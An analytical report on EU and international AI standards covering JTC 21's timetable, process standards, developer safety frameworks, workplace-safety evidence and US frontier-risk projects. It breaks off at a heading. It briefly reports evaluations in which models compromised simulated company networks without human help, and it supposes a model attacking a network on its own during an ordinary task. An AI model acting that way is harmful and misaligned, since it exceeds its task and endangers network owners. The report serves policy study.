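Nobody can tell from the published examples which individual was responsible for a change, and the rules make it hard to find out. JTC 21's code of conduct limits what members may reveal about one another without consent. The committee's minutes are not public, and even its internal platform records only the national body that appointed each expert. One member from a non-profit felt unable to discuss who was on the committee.

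A researcher therefore cannot easily publish a list of accepted proposals and the objections each one overcame. Funders and colleagues mostly have to rely on the researcher's own account, which may exaggerate some successes and omit others that the researcher thought it improper to describe.

Anyone can read the May 2026 draft of the risk management standard, and comparing it with the final text, when that appears, would help show whether an expert had an effect. Suppose the May draft lacks the Berlin researcher's sentence on retesting, the researcher then submits it as a comment, and the final standard contains it in nearly the same words. That would be fairly good evidence that the comment changed the standard.

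A match between an expert's proposal and the final standard would not prove that the expert caused the change. Three countries and a hospital association may have asked for the same thing, or the Commission may have demanded it. Shared wording is better evidence than a shared subject, since any competent group writing about AI risk would mention cyberattacks. An unusual phrase or exception that appears in both texts is harder to explain as coincidence.

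Such a comparison also leaves out the working group's earlier drafts, which remain confidential. Members can change the text most easily at that stage, and an editor's choices matter most then. The comparison also cannot show that a researcher kept a bad test out of the standard, because the test would appear in neither version.

Researchers could fill part of the gap. According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy lets the original owner of a contribution keep using it, as long as this does not harm the use of the common work. A researcher could ask the national body for permission to publish their own proposals after the standard comes out, without revealing what anyone else said.

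The AI Standards Lab has published its catalogue, so when JTC 21 releases its risk checklist, anyone can look for matching entries. A funder who wants an answer sooner could ask a few other members of the working group, including someone from a company, whether the researcher's proposals changed the draft, though the rules may limit what they can say.

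## Whether standards are too slow for frontier AI

JTC 21 finished its first AI Act standard more than a year late and was still working on the others in October 2026. At that pace, a standard that required a particular test for frontier models would probably be out of date before anyone had to follow it. Other clauses go out of date much more slowly, so whether standards are too slow depends on what a researcher wants the committee to write.

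### The JTC 21 timetable

The AI Act standards are a good test of how fast a committee can work under pressure, because the European Commission set a deadline and sent officials to the meetings. JTC 21 also had a head start. According to Pouget and colleagues, it first met in June 2021, almost two years before the formal request, because it expected one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, for delivery by 30 April 2025 |
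| 9 April 2024 | Work on the risk management standard begins |
| 30 April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues an amended request, due on 31 August; JTC 21 misses that date too |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work; the quality management draft goes to enquiry |
| January 2026 | The national bodies reject the quality management draft |
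| 7 May 2026 | The risk management draft goes to enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The vote on the revised quality management standard closes, and it passes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish it as EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates the legal effect of the Commission's citation to 14 October. The Commission took about three months to cite the finished standard, so most of the delay came before publication. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives October 2026 as the publication date, but that was the month of the citation.

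As the work fell behind, the forecast completion dates slipped too. In August 2024, JTC 21's chair expected to finish the requested standards by the end of 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC aimed for the last quarter of 2026. That December, the group writing the risk management standard hoped to complete its draft within weeks, but the draft did not reach enquiry until May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date in the catalogue. CEN and CENELEC now project publication on 30 March 2027.

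The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, but by late October 2026 only EN 18286 had been published. The nine remaining areas included risk management, robustness and cybersecurity. Plans for some drafts were still changing. In December 2025, ETUC expected a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry the next month. By July 2026, ILNAS listed three separate drafts on those subjects, all under development.

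The delay has affected the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems and lists late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, the Commission is also drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are still missing in 2027.

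JTC 21 has not been especially slow, however, by the normal pace of standardization. An ISO committee usually chooses a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months for a new standard, from project approval to publication. CEN and CENELEC started the risk management project in April 2024, so if the standard appears in March 2027, it will have taken just under 36 months. The Commission had allowed 23 months for the whole batch of standards, and almost 11 of those had passed before this project began.

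### Why the work took so long

Part of the delay comes from how these committees work. Their experts are unpaid, national comments conflict, and newcomers reopen settled questions. The experts also try to agree unanimously before they pass on a draft, and settle for consensus only if they cannot.

The risk management draft gives some idea of where the time goes. It runs to 71 pages, with twelve clauses and several annexes, and the definitions alone fill about fifteen pages. In November 2025, ETUC reported that the group had finished reviewing objections to the definitions and the clause after them, and was still working on the next one.

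The breadth of the request added to the work. JTC 21 had to cover ten subjects at once, in texts that companies would use together, and it set up a separate forum to look for gaps and contradictions between them. The experts also had to work from a request based on a draft law that was still changing. The Commission made the request fourteen months before the EU published the final AI Act, and amended it to refer to the final text almost a year after publication.

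In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates over working methods and the rules on who could take part. Smith built a public website to track the standards because people outside the committee found their progress so hard to follow. In an earlier post, Smith pointed to the more basic problem that the Commission was asking for standards on subjects with "no existing state of the art". European bodies usually save time by adapting international standards, but they had nothing suitable to adapt in those areas.

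Smith also lists older European standards that ran late. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade, and Smith suggests that AI may be harder to standardise than cement.

A standard for frontier models would avoid some of these problems, because it could cover one subject and its drafters would know what the law requires. But the shortage of experts would probably be worse, and there would be even less settled practice to write down.

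The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from request to citation. A standard requested in January 2027 would gain legal effect around mid-2030 if it took equally long. A narrow project with a good first draft might take much less time. Still, someone who expects the most dangerous period to come in the next two years has little reason to wait for a harmonised standard.

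### Eight months in cyber capability

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

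The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, nobody had planted a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on it.

The models went from beating the institute's small network to beating its hardest one in about eight months, less than half the length of ISO's shortest usual schedule. Those months were also the most productive in JTC 21's work on the AI Act. The risk management draft reached enquiry, and EN 18286 passed its vote, was published and gained legal effect.

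This is a single measurement of one kind of risk. Other dangerous capabilities may grow more slowly, and most are harder to measure. A committee cannot know in advance which capabilities will change little while it drafts a standard.

### Requirements that would survive the change

If SC 42 had published a standard on cyber testing in April 2026, some of its possible requirements would have held up much better than others.

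| Requirement | Usefulness in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run the model against the small test network | Can still identify weak models, but cannot separate strong models from much stronger ones |
| Apply a fixed list of safeguards if the model beats that network | May be too weak for models that can beat the harder network |
| Test the model once a year | Could miss the whole change |
| Test again after retraining, or after giving the model new tools | Still useful |
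| Use a test that is hard enough to show the model's limits | Still useful, if someone has built one |
| Decide before testing which results would stop a release | Still useful |

The yearly test can go out of date, even though it looks like a process requirement, because it assumes that a model tested in January will still be typical in December. The Berlin researcher's sentence is better because it ties new tests to changes in the system. But it doesn't cover the case where attackers find a new way to use a model that its developer has not changed. A stronger version would also require new tests when outside evidence shows that earlier ones underestimated what the model can do.

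A fixed threshold can also last if it is cautious enough. A rule that companies must add strong safeguards before releasing any model that can beat the small network would still make sense in December. But by then it would apply to more models, and companies that had expected to stay below the threshold would have a reason to ask for a higher one. The committee could then spend its next revision defending a threshold that everyone had accepted when it affected hardly any companies.

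JTC 21's risk management draft mostly avoids fixed numbers. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. It also has a clause on updating those criteria, and others on collecting and reviewing information after a system is on the market. Much of this could still apply after a large jump in capability because each provider has to supply the details, which also gives providers a good deal of discretion.

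The draft also tells providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which could bring new tests into use without a revision of the standard. But the best test for a frontier model may be a few weeks old and known to only a handful of teams. A company could argue, perhaps correctly, that such a test is not yet generally acknowledged.

### Faster procedures

ISO has several ways to publish sooner, and most of them cut down on voting.

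A technical specification needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, but skips the wider enquiry. The committee reviews it within three years, whereas a full standard can go five years before a review, so the format suits test methods that experts expect to change. The committee still has to write the text, though. In the EU, only a full European Standard can become a harmonised standard, so a technical specification also lacks the main legal attraction of JTC 21's work.

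A **publicly available specification** is easier still to approve. ISO's general rules require only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. The document lasts three years and can be extended once, after which ISO must turn it into something more permanent or withdraw it. This expiry date is an advantage for a frontier test because nobody has to argue for withdrawing the test when it becomes outdated.

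The joint committee of ISO and IEC uses the same name for the route Cihon described, in which outside organisations submit finished specifications. This works much like ISO's **fast-track procedure**, which sends an existing standard straight to the enquiry. Both save years of committee drafting if someone else has done the work well, but most countries first see the text when it is nearly complete. NIST's zero drafts are meant to save some of the same time at an earlier stage.

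The October 2025 package allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. For EN 18286, this would have saved at most 20 weeks, the time between the end of its enquiry and the close of its formal vote. It saved no time, because the national bodies rejected the draft at the enquiry and the revised text needed a formal vote.

The package's other change, the small drafting group for late drafts, addressed the bigger problem, which was slow drafting. The risk management standard spent 25 months in drafting before its enquiry, while an enquiry and a formal vote together take about five months. A few people who know the subject can write much faster than a large working group. But none of the other requested standards had come out a year later. The package has fallen well short of what CEN and CENELEC hoped for, though the standards might have been even later without it.

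On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering proposals for new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. The pause probably helps the late drafts, but a researcher who wants JTC 21 to start work on frontier models may have to wait for it to end or take the proposal to SC 42.

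Paying experts would address the drafting problem without taking decisions away from the members. The European Commission says StandICT has given more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts across all of information technology. That is roughly €8,000 each, which helps with expenses but would cover only a small part of an engineer's annual salary. The Commission also gives the standards bodies grants that can pay for outside experts where the bodies lack expertise.

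### Scrutiny and staying power

Some members of JTC 21's working groups objected to the October decisions, and the chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. They had good reason to worry about the comments, because if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee leaves the comments for the next version. The Berlin researcher could persuade Germany to ask for retesting, and the draft could still pass and be published without that change.

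A country that broadly likes a draft but wants a few changes may therefore do better by voting no, since a yes could delay those changes for years. Some countries may have reasoned this way about the quality management draft in January 2026.

That draft is also the best evidence for keeping the enquiry. The working group approved it unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies rejected it about three months later. If the experts' agreement had been enough, it would have become the standard. The extra round produced a revised text that passed. It is less clear how much better the revised text is, or whether the improvement was worth the wait.

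A faster process can also favour companies with teams of standards specialists, since a researcher working alone may not have time to review a long draft. JTC 21 decided in late 2025 to put strict time limits on resolving comments, which should help it finish but leaves less time to explain an unfamiliar risk.

But slow scrutiny also has a drawback, because standards that take years to write also take years to correct. SC 42 published its main standard on AI terminology in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Its members did not approve an amendment on generative AI until late 2025, when an amendment on AI agents was still a future project. A mistake in a rushed standard could stay in force just as long, so publishing a first edition quickly is worthwhile only if a revision follows. CEN and CENELEC have said that JTC 21 will start preparing the next versions immediately after publication,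 but they have not promised a completion date.

The same slowness is an advantage for a clause that stays relevant over time. A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes. But if the sentence on retesting gets into a European standard, a developer that wants to remove it will have to join the committee, find allies in other countries and wait for the next revision.

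## Whether process standards reduce frontier risk

A company can follow every step of the current AI risk standards and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous, because the standards let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Research on workplace safety suggests that standards of this kind can still reduce ordinary accidents, often by 10% to 20%, but there is no comparable evidence for frontier AI.

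### What the main texts require

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system*, 2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Top management must write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable, assess its risks against them, and choose controls (measures that change a risk).

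The standard includes an annex of reference controls. A company can omit some of them if it gives its reasons in a statement of applicability, and one permitted reason is that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Designated managers must then approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than JTC 21's dispute over the word "risk" suggests. Companies must assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves, and a note allows them to use the definition of risk from safety standards. But the risks they have to identify are those that help or hinder their own AI objectives. If a developer's objectives don't mention harm to outsiders, coverage of that harm depends largely on a separate impact assessment, which the standard also requires. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but EN 18286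 is the standard that supports the AI Act.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Guidance on risk management* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, contains only advice, which companies can adapt to their own circumstances. It follows the structure of ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, and adds points about AI, but none for the first three principles it lists. The guidance on the fourth principle, including other people, advises companies to talk to a wide range of groups because AI may affect many of them.

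The draft European standard, prEN 18228, is more demanding. CEN and CENELEC wrote it for providers of AI systems and excluded risks to the provider's own organisation. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It has clauses on the provider's policy for setting its criteria, staff competence, and a file of risk records. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse.

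CEN and CENELEC's draft also ranks controls by preference, according to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. Safer design comes first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. If the overall remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market. Details may still change, since the German public enquiry on the draft ran until 11 November 2026.

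An auditor could use the three texts quite differently.

| Text | The auditor could object if | The auditor would struggle to object if |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has no risk criteria, cannot justify leaving out a control, or has no manager's approval for the remaining risk | The criteria permit a high risk |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nothing, since it is only guidance | The company ignores most of it |
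| prEN 18228 | The criteria have no objective basis, the file omits an obvious misuse, or the company relied on a warning where a safer design was possible | The company accepts more risk than its competitors do |

Some of these checks are more substantial than they may seem. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. An auditor could ask two of the company's teams to assess the same model separately. If one team rates the risk low and the other rates it severe, the process is faulty, whichever team is right.

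The draft European standard defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". An auditor could cite this definition against a company with very loose criteria, but cannot use it to measure anything.

Product rules can be much more exact. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test, and the scores the test must reach. By contrast, when the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

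Pouget and Zuhdi attribute the difference partly to how engineers check their work. Engineers can take conventional software apart and verify each component, but they have to judge a machine learning system mostly by testing it, and the results may not hold in new situations. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 therefore give little help in setting the criteria for acceptable risk that they require or recommend.

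### What developers' own frameworks add

Frontier safety frameworks have nearly the opposite strengths. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They chose these five frameworks because they were among the longest-established, not because they were the best. The standards included ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO 14971 for medical devices, and a guide to writing safety standards. The researchers did not focus on ISO/IEC 42001, because risk management is only one part of it.

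The 23 authors came from 16 organisations, including Oxford, SaferAI, MIT and the Standards Council of Canada. None listed a frontier developer as their employer. Several, such as James Gealy and Koen Holtman, work on AI standards, so they had some reason to expect standards to be useful.

The frameworks were better at linking a finding to an action. Meta ties its risk thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold the model, or release it. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and assesses the model in more depth if it finds any. General risk standards rarely include triggers like these or call for testing by outsiders, and those in the comparison do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents.

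The companies' frameworks seldom explained how a capability threshold relates to the severity or likelihood of harm. Most thresholds describe a catastrophic scenario in words. It is unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks represents the same risk as a "high" level for biological weapons, or why companies set the thresholds where they did. Aviation regulators, by contrast, set a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

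Developers also rarely described how they combine the results of different tests, or what they do not know. These findings cover published documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The frameworks date from 2025, and companies revise them often.

Ziosi and colleagues recommended that a future standard require companies to justify their thresholds and connect them to severity and likelihood. They also wanted defined triggers for bringing in outside experts and protected channels for reporting problems. A committee could adopt any of these without first agreeing how much risk is acceptable.

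### A worked example: help with network attacks

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that can help someone break into a company's network. The figures below are invented.

The developer first has to identify the risk. This is quick, because its own framework probably has a short list of dangers that includes cyberattacks. Under a risk management standard, the developer describes how the product could hurt someone. It might write that it sells the model as a programming assistant, that criminals will foreseeably misuse it, and that an attack could shut down a hospital's computers and delay treatment.

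Working through the steps of the process can reveal dangers that a list would miss, such as a model attacking a network on its own during an ordinary task. But the process starts from a product's intended purpose, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model is not tied to a single use. The developer may need to monitor customers after release to learn what they use the model for.

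The definition of harm also affects what goes into the file. In CEN and CENELEC's draft, damage to property or critical infrastructure counts as harm only if it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights. An attack that cost a retailer €50 million might therefore not count, although the theft of its customers' data would, because it interferes with their right to privacy.

The developer then analyses the risk by running the model against a test network, following its framework. The model gets in on six of ten attempts. The threshold is five, so the model counts as dangerous. The test doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed or how many people they would hurt.

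To estimate the risk as the standards define it, the developer has to make several more assumptions. It expects 2 million users and assumes that 1 in 100,000 will attempt a serious attack each year, or 20 attempts. It also assumes that one in ten attempts will succeed only because of the model's help, which makes two successful attacks a year. If a quarter of those endanger patients or the public, the model will cause one such attack every two years on average.

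Next, the developer compares this estimate with its criteria. Suppose it has decided to accept no more than one dangerous attack every ten years. The estimated risk is five times that limit, so the developer has to reduce it or keep the model off the market.

Many companies use a matrix for this step instead of a numerical limit. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that these companies sort each risk by severity and likelihood, usually on a three-by-three or five-by-five grid, and check whether that combination is acceptable. In their example, the highest severity level covers serious injury, permanent impairment and death. One death and ten thousand deaths would get the same severity rating, so a developer worried about catastrophes would need to add higher levels.

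The developer would treat the risk in the order of preference that VDE describes. It could first make the design safer by leaving the most dangerous attack techniques out of the training data, then add protective measures, such as filtering requests and giving only verified security firms full access. A warning in the user manual comes last. This order comes from product safety, where users normally want to avoid accidents too, but a warning would not deter a criminal.

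The risk left after treatment is the residual risk. If the safeguards stop nine of every ten attempts, the estimate falls to one dangerous attack every 20 years, which is within the limit. If they stop only half, the estimate is one every four years, which still exceeds the limit. The decision to release therefore depends on how well someone has tested the safeguards. The European draft has a clause on verifying controls, but risk standards rarely require an outside team to verify them.

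The draft has a separate clause on overall residual risk. Suppose the model poses five unrelated dangers, each likely to cause a serious incident once every 20 years. Each is within the limit, but together they would cause one every four years. A framework that checks each danger against its own threshold could miss the combined risk.

### How to comply and accept a high risk

The developer could also release the model without safeguards and still meet the documentation requirements, for example by choosing a looser limit. If it accepts one dangerous attack a year, perhaps arguing that hospitals already suffer many attacks unrelated to its model, the original estimate falls well within that limit.

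The other way is to assume that fewer customers will attempt an attack.

| | Attempts not stopped each year | Dangerous attacks | Within one every ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, no safeguards | 20 | One every 2 years | No |
| Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts | 2 | One every 20 years | Yes |
| No safeguards, but only 1 user in a million assumed to attempt an attack | 2 | One every 20 years | Yes |

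The safeguards and the more optimistic assumption produce the same number in the risk file, but only the safeguards protect anyone.

A company that sets a loose risk limit and assumes few customers would attempt an attack could still show an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor criteria, an assessment and a manager's approval. Its lower risk estimate could even justify leaving out some of the reference controls. The loose limit would be harder to defend under the European draft, which calls for objective criteria. The assumption about customers is harder to catch under either text because nobody knows how many would attempt an attack. Experts can refuse to endorse a bad test, as Holtman argued, but no committee reviews the assumptions in a company's risk file.

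New research might show that the assumption is wrong, but the European draft's definition of the state of the art does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage.

A capability threshold is easier to check than a guess about what criminals will do, because another team can repeat the test and see whether the model breaks in on six of ten attempts. A good standard might therefore use both methods. For instance, it could require the provider to have an outside team test the safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, however few attackers the provider expects. The committee could write that clause without agreeing on an acceptable number of attacks.

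### Records, responsibility and paperwork

Even the weak version of the process leaves a record. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, an investigator can look up who assumed one attacker per million users and who approved the release. A manager who must sign for the residual risk also has a reason to ask where the figure came from. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards make top management ultimately responsible and distinguish the people who manage risk from those who oversee that work.

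Writing an assumption down also makes it easier for people to notice if it is wrong. If the developer's written estimate was two serious attempts a year and its monitoring after release finds 15 in the first year, it has to correct the estimate or explain why it should stand.

A duty to assess and record risks can outlast any particular test, but its other benefits depend on someone with authority reading the records. A company might decide to release a model, then ask its compliance staff to produce a risk assessment that supports the decision. The documents could look much the same as those of a company that changed its plans because of what it found in its own assessment.

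Paperwork also takes time from people who could be testing the model. If a safety team of ten spends a fifth of its week on records that nobody uses, it loses the equivalent of two people's work. The case for process standards therefore depends on how often the procedures change what companies do.

### Evidence from workplace safety

Researchers have studied this question most usefully in workplace safety, where management standards also prescribe procedures and where there are enough injuries to count.

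In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The certified workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones even before certification, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect.

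The researchers matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury numbers changed over time. If injuries fell by 30% at certified workplaces and by 10% at the others, for example, this method would attribute only the difference to certification. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

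The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells certification. BSI overstated the evidence when it described the benefits as conclusively proven. Managers who sought certification may have been improving safety in other ways at the same time, and matching cannot fully rule this out. The study is still much better evidence than a count of certificates.

Canadian studies of the Certificate of Recognition (COR) scheme found a somewhat smaller effect. *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*, from the Canadian research institute IWH, reports that participation in two provinces was linked to a 12% to 14% greater reduction in injuries that kept people off work. The Alberta study, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, used the same kind of matched comparison. The researchers found no such effect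 on injuries that did not keep people off work, or among the smallest employers.

A later study of construction firms in Ontario found 28% lower injury rates, according to IHSA's *New study confirms the COR™ standard’s big health and safety benefits* (2022). IHSA runs the scheme there, so it had good reason to publicise a large figure.

How well a company complies also seems to matter. Firms need a score of 80% to pass a COR audit. Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* reports a clear and consistent difference in injury rates between firms that only just passed and those that scored 96% or more. Six of the 14 audit elements accounted for most of the difference, including hazard assessment, training, inspections, and records and statistics.

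The link between audit scores and safety is some evidence that such audits measure more than paperwork, although safer firms may simply find it easier to score well. It also means that a certificate alone leaves out useful information, so an AI auditor would tell customers more by publishing scores for each part of a developer's risk management than by publishing only a pass.

The most recent study, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026), is less encouraging. It followed 1,680 Ontario firms for up to four years after they joined a safety programme, and matched each with a similar firm that did not join. Firms in the programme work through safety topics, have their progress checked, and earn a rebate on their insurance premiums, though it is not a certification scheme. The programme began just before the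 COVID-19 pandemic, so the researchers calculated the results with and without COVID-19 claims.

| Firms | Claims counted | Change in lost-time injury rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group to join | All | +3% | −10% to +17% |
| First group to join | Without COVID-19 | −9% | −16% to 0% |
| Second group to join | All | −11% | −24% to +3% |
| Second group to join | Without COVID-19 | −11% | −18% to −2% |
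| Manufacturing | Without COVID-19 | −19% | −32% to −4% |
| Construction | Without COVID-19 | −9% | −24% to +9% |
| Healthcare | Without COVID-19 | +11% | −5% to +29% |

Manufacturers clearly did better than their matched competitors, but the results for construction and healthcare are consistent with no effect, and small and medium-sized firms showed no clear improvement. The same general procedures can evidently work well in one industry and poorly in another, so the average result from factories is an uncertain guide to how well those procedures would work at an AI developer.

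Employers also have stronger reasons to prevent injuries than developers have to prevent attacks on strangers. An employer loses the injured worker's time and may pay higher insurance premiums, while the hospital in the worked example may not even be the developer's customer.

Even if the best American estimate, a 20% reduction, carried over, it would not be enough in that example. Dangerous attacks would fall from one every two years to one every two and a half. That would be well worth having, but the developer needed a fivefold reduction to meet its own limit. Researchers would also struggle to detect a 20% change, since there are only a few frontier developers and the worst harms are rare.

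The pandemic results may be the most relevant to frontier AI because they involve a danger that the programme's designers had not planned for. The designers added pandemic topics in 2020, but neither group of joiners showed a clear reduction in injuries when COVID-19 claims were included. The comparison with AI is loose, since employers could not control how the virus spread outside work, but the result fits the idea that general procedures work best against dangers people already know how to control. A developer facing a new AI capability may follow the whole procedure and still not know which safeguards work.

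## Whether the standards bind frontier developers

No standard from a national committee yet requires a frontier developer to address severe risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but JTC 21's standards don't cover those duties. California requires large developers to explain how they use standards, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but both states let developers decide how much to use them. Beyond these laws, a standard's effect depends on whether customers, insurers and courts care about it.

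### JTC 21's standards and the Code of Practice

The AI Act treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models separately. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its intended use. A frontier model may be far more capable, but its developer sells it for almost any purpose, so a different chapter of the Act applies. In the September 2025 talk, Hallensleben compared the guidance for the two categories.

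| | JTC 21's harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Duties covered | Articles 8 to 15, on high-risk systems | Articles 53 and 55, on general-purpose models |
| Technology | All types of AI | Generative AI only |
| Place in the supply chain | Late, close to the final use | Early |
| Who decides on the text | National standards bodies | The Commission's AI Office |

The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to join a national committee. A member of the German mirror committee can persuade Germany's standards body to vote against a weak JTC 21 draft, but that body has no vote on the Code.

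The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* has the same limits. It concerns high-risk systems and notes that the Act's requirements apply in light of a system's intended purpose. Applying requirements by intended purpose works well enough for hiring software but poorly for many frontier risks, since no developer intends its model to help someone make a biological weapon. JTC 21's draft on risk management does cover foreseeable misuse, but only for products that the Act classes as high-risk.

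The division could change, because harmonised standards can also cover general-purpose models under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The Commission must request standards for all the high-risk requirements "without undue delay", and for the model duties "as applicable". The words "as applicable" appear to let the Commission wait, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, it had still not requested standards for the models in October 2026.

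Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was deliberately delaying the standards to test the Code first, and that the delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. By then, changes in the technology or the law might have made the standards less relevant.

Someone who joined JTC 21 to reduce frontier risk is therefore mostly working on the wrong duties, at least for now, though the work can still affect frontier developers in a few ways.

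A developer that sells a high-risk product built on its own model, such as a hiring assistant, would have to meet the high-risk duties for that product. The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union generally make the AI Office the sole supervisor of such a system when the same corporate group built both the system and the model. The officials who check the developer's conduct under the model rules would then also see the product's risk file, and could notice if the two were inconsistent.

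More often, another company will build the high-risk product on top of a frontier model. That company cannot repeat most of the developer's safety tests. If the risk management standard required it to retest whenever the underlying model changed, it would need to know about each change. The Act already makes model providers share some documentation with companies that build on their models, and a standard could lead those companies to ask more precise questions. But a developer can fail to answer a small customer's questions satisfactorily without losing much business.

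Third, the Commission may eventually request standards for general-purpose models, and the drafters may start from JTC 21's existing texts. In that case, a researcher who had improved the definition of risk or the clause on misuse would have helped with the frontier standard years in advance. This is a reasonable bet for someone already on the committee but a weaker reason to join, because the Commission may wait for years or keep the Code.

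None of these routes does much about a model that a developer is still training or uses only for its own research.

### The postponed duties

The high-risk duties also won't apply for some time. Hallensleben's slides gave August 2026 as the deadline, with a question mark. The duties for standalone systems, such as hiring tools, have since been delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

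Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that part of the reason for delaying the law was to give companies the standards and other guidance before they had to comply. This shows how much the EU relies on its committees, but it is unwelcome for safety researchers, because a long argument in a working group can improve a clause and also help delay the law that the clause supports.

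The new timetable leaves companies little time to prepare. If the risk management standard comes out in March 2027 as planned, and the Commission cites it as quickly as it did EN 18286, they will have about five months before December.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Parliamentary Research Service dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Frontier developers in the EU have therefore had legal duties throughout the delay, and have had to use the Code or their own reading of the Act to work out how to meet them.

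### The American project on frontier AI

The US committee has a project specifically on frontier risk, INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, which ANSI announced on 16 June 2026. It covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct risks they may pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management process.

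This matches a safety researcher's interests much better than anything the Commission has requested from JTC 21. The researcher would not have to argue that catastrophic misuse belongs in the document and could spend that time on what developers should do about it.

ANSI's announcement names no formal sponsor, but the Frontier Model Forum is prominent in it. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project there and said the standard would keep frontier risk management in step with the technology. ANSI also chose him to moderate a session on the project at its summit in Denver on 29 July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

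The Frontier Model Forum describes itself in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) as an industry-supported non-profit that draws on the technical expertise of its member firms. Those firms had already reached some agreement before the forum commented on NIST's draft about testing. The forum can do the same at INCITS, where a group that arrives with an agreed position and people who know how frontier models work will probably write much of the first draft.

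Whether this is good for safety depends on who else takes part. One complaint about SC 42 was that the developers were absent, and a standard they helped write is more likely to be adopted. But they also have the most to gain from a framework that describes what they already do. ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join, and anyone interested can contact INCITS. A few well-prepared academics could make a difference, especially if they propose text on points where the companies' own frameworks are weak, such as how a capability threshold relates to the severity of harm.

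The announcement gave no completion date. If the project followed ISO's usual schedules of 18 to 36 months, the standard would appear between December 2027 and June 2029. This is a rough estimate because American procedures differ.

### What California and New York require

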